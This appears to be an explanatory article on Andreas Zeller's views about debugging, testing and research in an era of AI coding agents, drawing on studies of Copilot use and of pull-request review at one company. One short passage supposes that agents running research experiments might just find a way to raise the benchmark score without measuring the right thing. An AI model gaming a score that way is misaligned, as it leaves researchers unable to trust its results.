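Debugging can take up a larger share of a programmer's time without taking more hours. Suppose a job takes ten days, five for writing the code and five for debugging it. If a model cuts the writing to one day and the debugging still takes five, debugging's share rises from 50% to 83%, but the programmer finishes four days sooner. The job takes longer with the model only if the model adds more than four days of debugging. Zeller thought this had happened, on a smaller scale, with his C++ port.

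He was also concerned that nobody can plan debugging. Testing is predictable because each added test is clear progress, but finding a defect can take hours, days or weeks. Zeller called this unpredictability the real business risk in software. He gave the example of game developers who learn that they have four weeks to fix all the bugs before a big release and end up working 20-hour shifts. He said earlier testing could avoid this. It also shortens the remaining debugging, because each check narrows the search.

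Generated code can make a schedule even more misleading. A model writes a program within seconds, so the project looks almost finished when the part that nobody can plan has only begun.

### What programmers learn

Zeller told Sudbery that programmers in training spend a lot of time building code, much less testing it and extremely little debugging it. He held similar views long before language models could write useful programs. In 2012, he announced a seven-hour online debugging course for the education company Udacity, in which participants were to build their own automated debugging tools.

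Among other things, he wants programmers to learn to use tools they already have. Most know that a debugger can halt a program at a chosen line. Fewer use watchpoints, which halt it whenever a chosen variable changes. If an invoice total turns negative for no obvious reason, a watchpoint can show which line changed it.

Debugging also requires programmers to question their assumptions about how the code works, since at least one assumption must be wrong. Someone who had a model write the code and never read it may have no such assumptions, and must first find out how the program works. That strengthens Zeller's case for teaching debugging, at least for people who still do it themselves. Coding agents now do much of the debugging, and their users may have more need to learn to state what a correct result looks like.

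### Leaving the experiments to agents

In April 2026, Zeller discussed the future of his own profession in a talk titled *Should Computer Scientists Experiment Less?* He gave it in Rio de Janeiro at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Harlan D. Mills Award. The title appears to reverse that of *Should Computer Scientists Experiment More?*, in which Tichy (1998) rejected 16 excuses that computer scientists gave for avoiding experiments.

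According to Zeller's abstract, by 2026 it was nearly impossible to present a new idea at ICSE without a strong evaluation. Researchers often provide one by running their new tool and its competitors on a benchmark, a shared set of test problems. Zeller argues that this requirement began as a filter for quality and turned into a competition for better numbers. AI agents will soon design and carry out the optimisations that improve these numbers, and they can also write and review the paper. Once anyone can produce good numbers automatically, such numbers are no longer evidence that a researcher has contributed much.

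Despite the title, he wants experiments to continue, but he thinks they are best left to autonomous agents, along with evaluations that apply only to a particular context. In his view, researchers should concentrate on creativity, abstraction and normativity, which means deciding what ought to hold.

Delta debugging, his best-known work, fits this division fairly well. It already runs experiments without a person, and an agent could try hundreds of variants of the algorithm and report which needs the fewest runs. Inventing the method took creativity, and seeing that the same search could work on both a program's input and changes to its code took abstraction. A person also had to decide what counted as a failure.

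Zeller calls these capabilities uniquely human, but the abstract gives no evidence for that. The claim is most doubtful for creativity and abstraction, which a model might acquire. Normativity is different because it also depends on who is entitled to decide. An agent might suggest which research problems matter, but the people who fund the work or live with its results may disagree.

Having agents run the experiments also creates a practical difficulty, because somebody must still check that the agents measured the right thing and didn't just find a way to raise the score. Checking this takes the kind of experimental skill that researchers would be handing over.

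Part of Zeller's argument predates coding agents. In the interview with Michely, he said that academia tends to reward many papers in established fields over unusual work that takes years to gain acceptance. When he applied for his professorship in Saarbrücken, he had fewer than ten papers, the fewest of any candidate, and he believes a filter based on publication numbers would have excluded him. None of the papers behind his eleven impact awards had won a best paper award when it came out. However, he called himself a survivor and did not recommend his path as a way to succeed.

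Others at the conference were asking similar questions. The announcement for a session there, ICSE's *SE next Research in the Agentic Era* (2026), described AI agents as increasingly able to build tools, run studies and write papers, and asked what the researcher's job would then be.

In 2025, Zeller expected people to go on debugging by hand for the time being, because models could not yet run and test their work for hours. The abstract of his award talk does not discuss programmers, so it does not revise that view. He came closer to revising it five weeks later, in his May 2026 keynote, when he predicted "super coders" that would learn by experimenting with programs. The two statements are compatible, because the keynote describes future systems that could run and test their work for that long, but his emphasis moved from the limits of current models to what later ones might do. He did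 not describe in the abstract what programmers would do once such systems existed.

### Do people still check the code?

People who decide what software should do also have to notice when it does something else. Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes a study of this by Sven Apel, a professor at Zeller's university, and his team. They asked 19 students with programming experience to develop algorithms and integrate them into a shared project. Twelve worked in pairs, and seven worked with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

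The students with Copilot were more likely to accept its suggestions without examining them, assuming the code would work. The human pairs asked more critical questions and talked about a wider range of topics, while exchanges with Copilot often stayed on the code itself. Apel attributed the lack of scrutiny to complacency and warned that it could lead to "technical debt", meaning extra work later to correct shortcuts and mistakes.

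This only weakly supports Zeller's expectation that vibe coding leaves more to debug. The groups were small, the participants were students, and the university's account covers how they treated the suggestions, not how many defects their programs contained. The narrower conversations also matter for education, since programmers learn a good deal from working with each other.

A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable picture of generated code. It analysed the work of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, a month before Zeller's interview came out, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer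 got merged into the company's code per month.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

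Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that debugging generally uses up the time a model saves. If every change had gone like Zeller's port, output would have fallen. The developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain, so they did not achieve it through anything like the game industry's 20-hour shifts. After allowing for size, the researchers also found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took slightly less time than others to get from the first saved change to the request. This measure would miss any debugging done before the first saved change.

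The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But programmers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain.

One estimate by Zeller and colleagues gives some support to his view. They estimated that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. At those rates, bug fixes would go from about one in seven pull requests to about one in five. The extra fixes may have corrected new defects in generated code, or old ones that nobody had had time to fix. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers opened more bug fixes than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. The study therefore doesn't show that generated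 code needed unusually many repairs. It also counted fixes rather than the hours spent on them, so it doesn't show whether debugging takes a larger share of the working day.

The evidence that checking became a bottleneck is stronger. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer commented on about as many requests as before, roughly three a month, and approved about twice as many without comment. AI-authored requests took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging. The company kept up mainly by sending more changes past human reviewers, not by having them review faster.

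Weiss makes the same diagnosis for the whole industry, but relies on older evidence. He cites a GitHub experiment in which programmers finished tasks about 55% faster with AI, and a METR study in which experienced developers using AI tools from early 2025 took 19% longer in code they knew well, mainly because of extra checking and correction. A study by He and colleagues found a clear gain in newer projects but only a small, statistically uncertain one in those begun before 2022, which suggests that the age of the code may also matter. This fits Zeller's view that models have more trouble where much depends on existing code, although the newer projects also used more modern technology.

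Weiss describes testers moving from writing individual tests to deciding what to test and interpreting the results. A single change in a large project can trigger several thousand tests, and AI tools help by selecting the relevant ones, grouping error messages and condensing logs. Teams then concentrate on the functions where a failure would do the most harm. Zeller's proposal for personalized fuzzing gives testers a similar role.

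Weiss expects people to keep deciding when to release software, and mentions that Amazon introduced stricter testing after AI tools caused outages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people had already given up some control over that decision. By the end of the study, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, and the company had begun to let software approve some of them.
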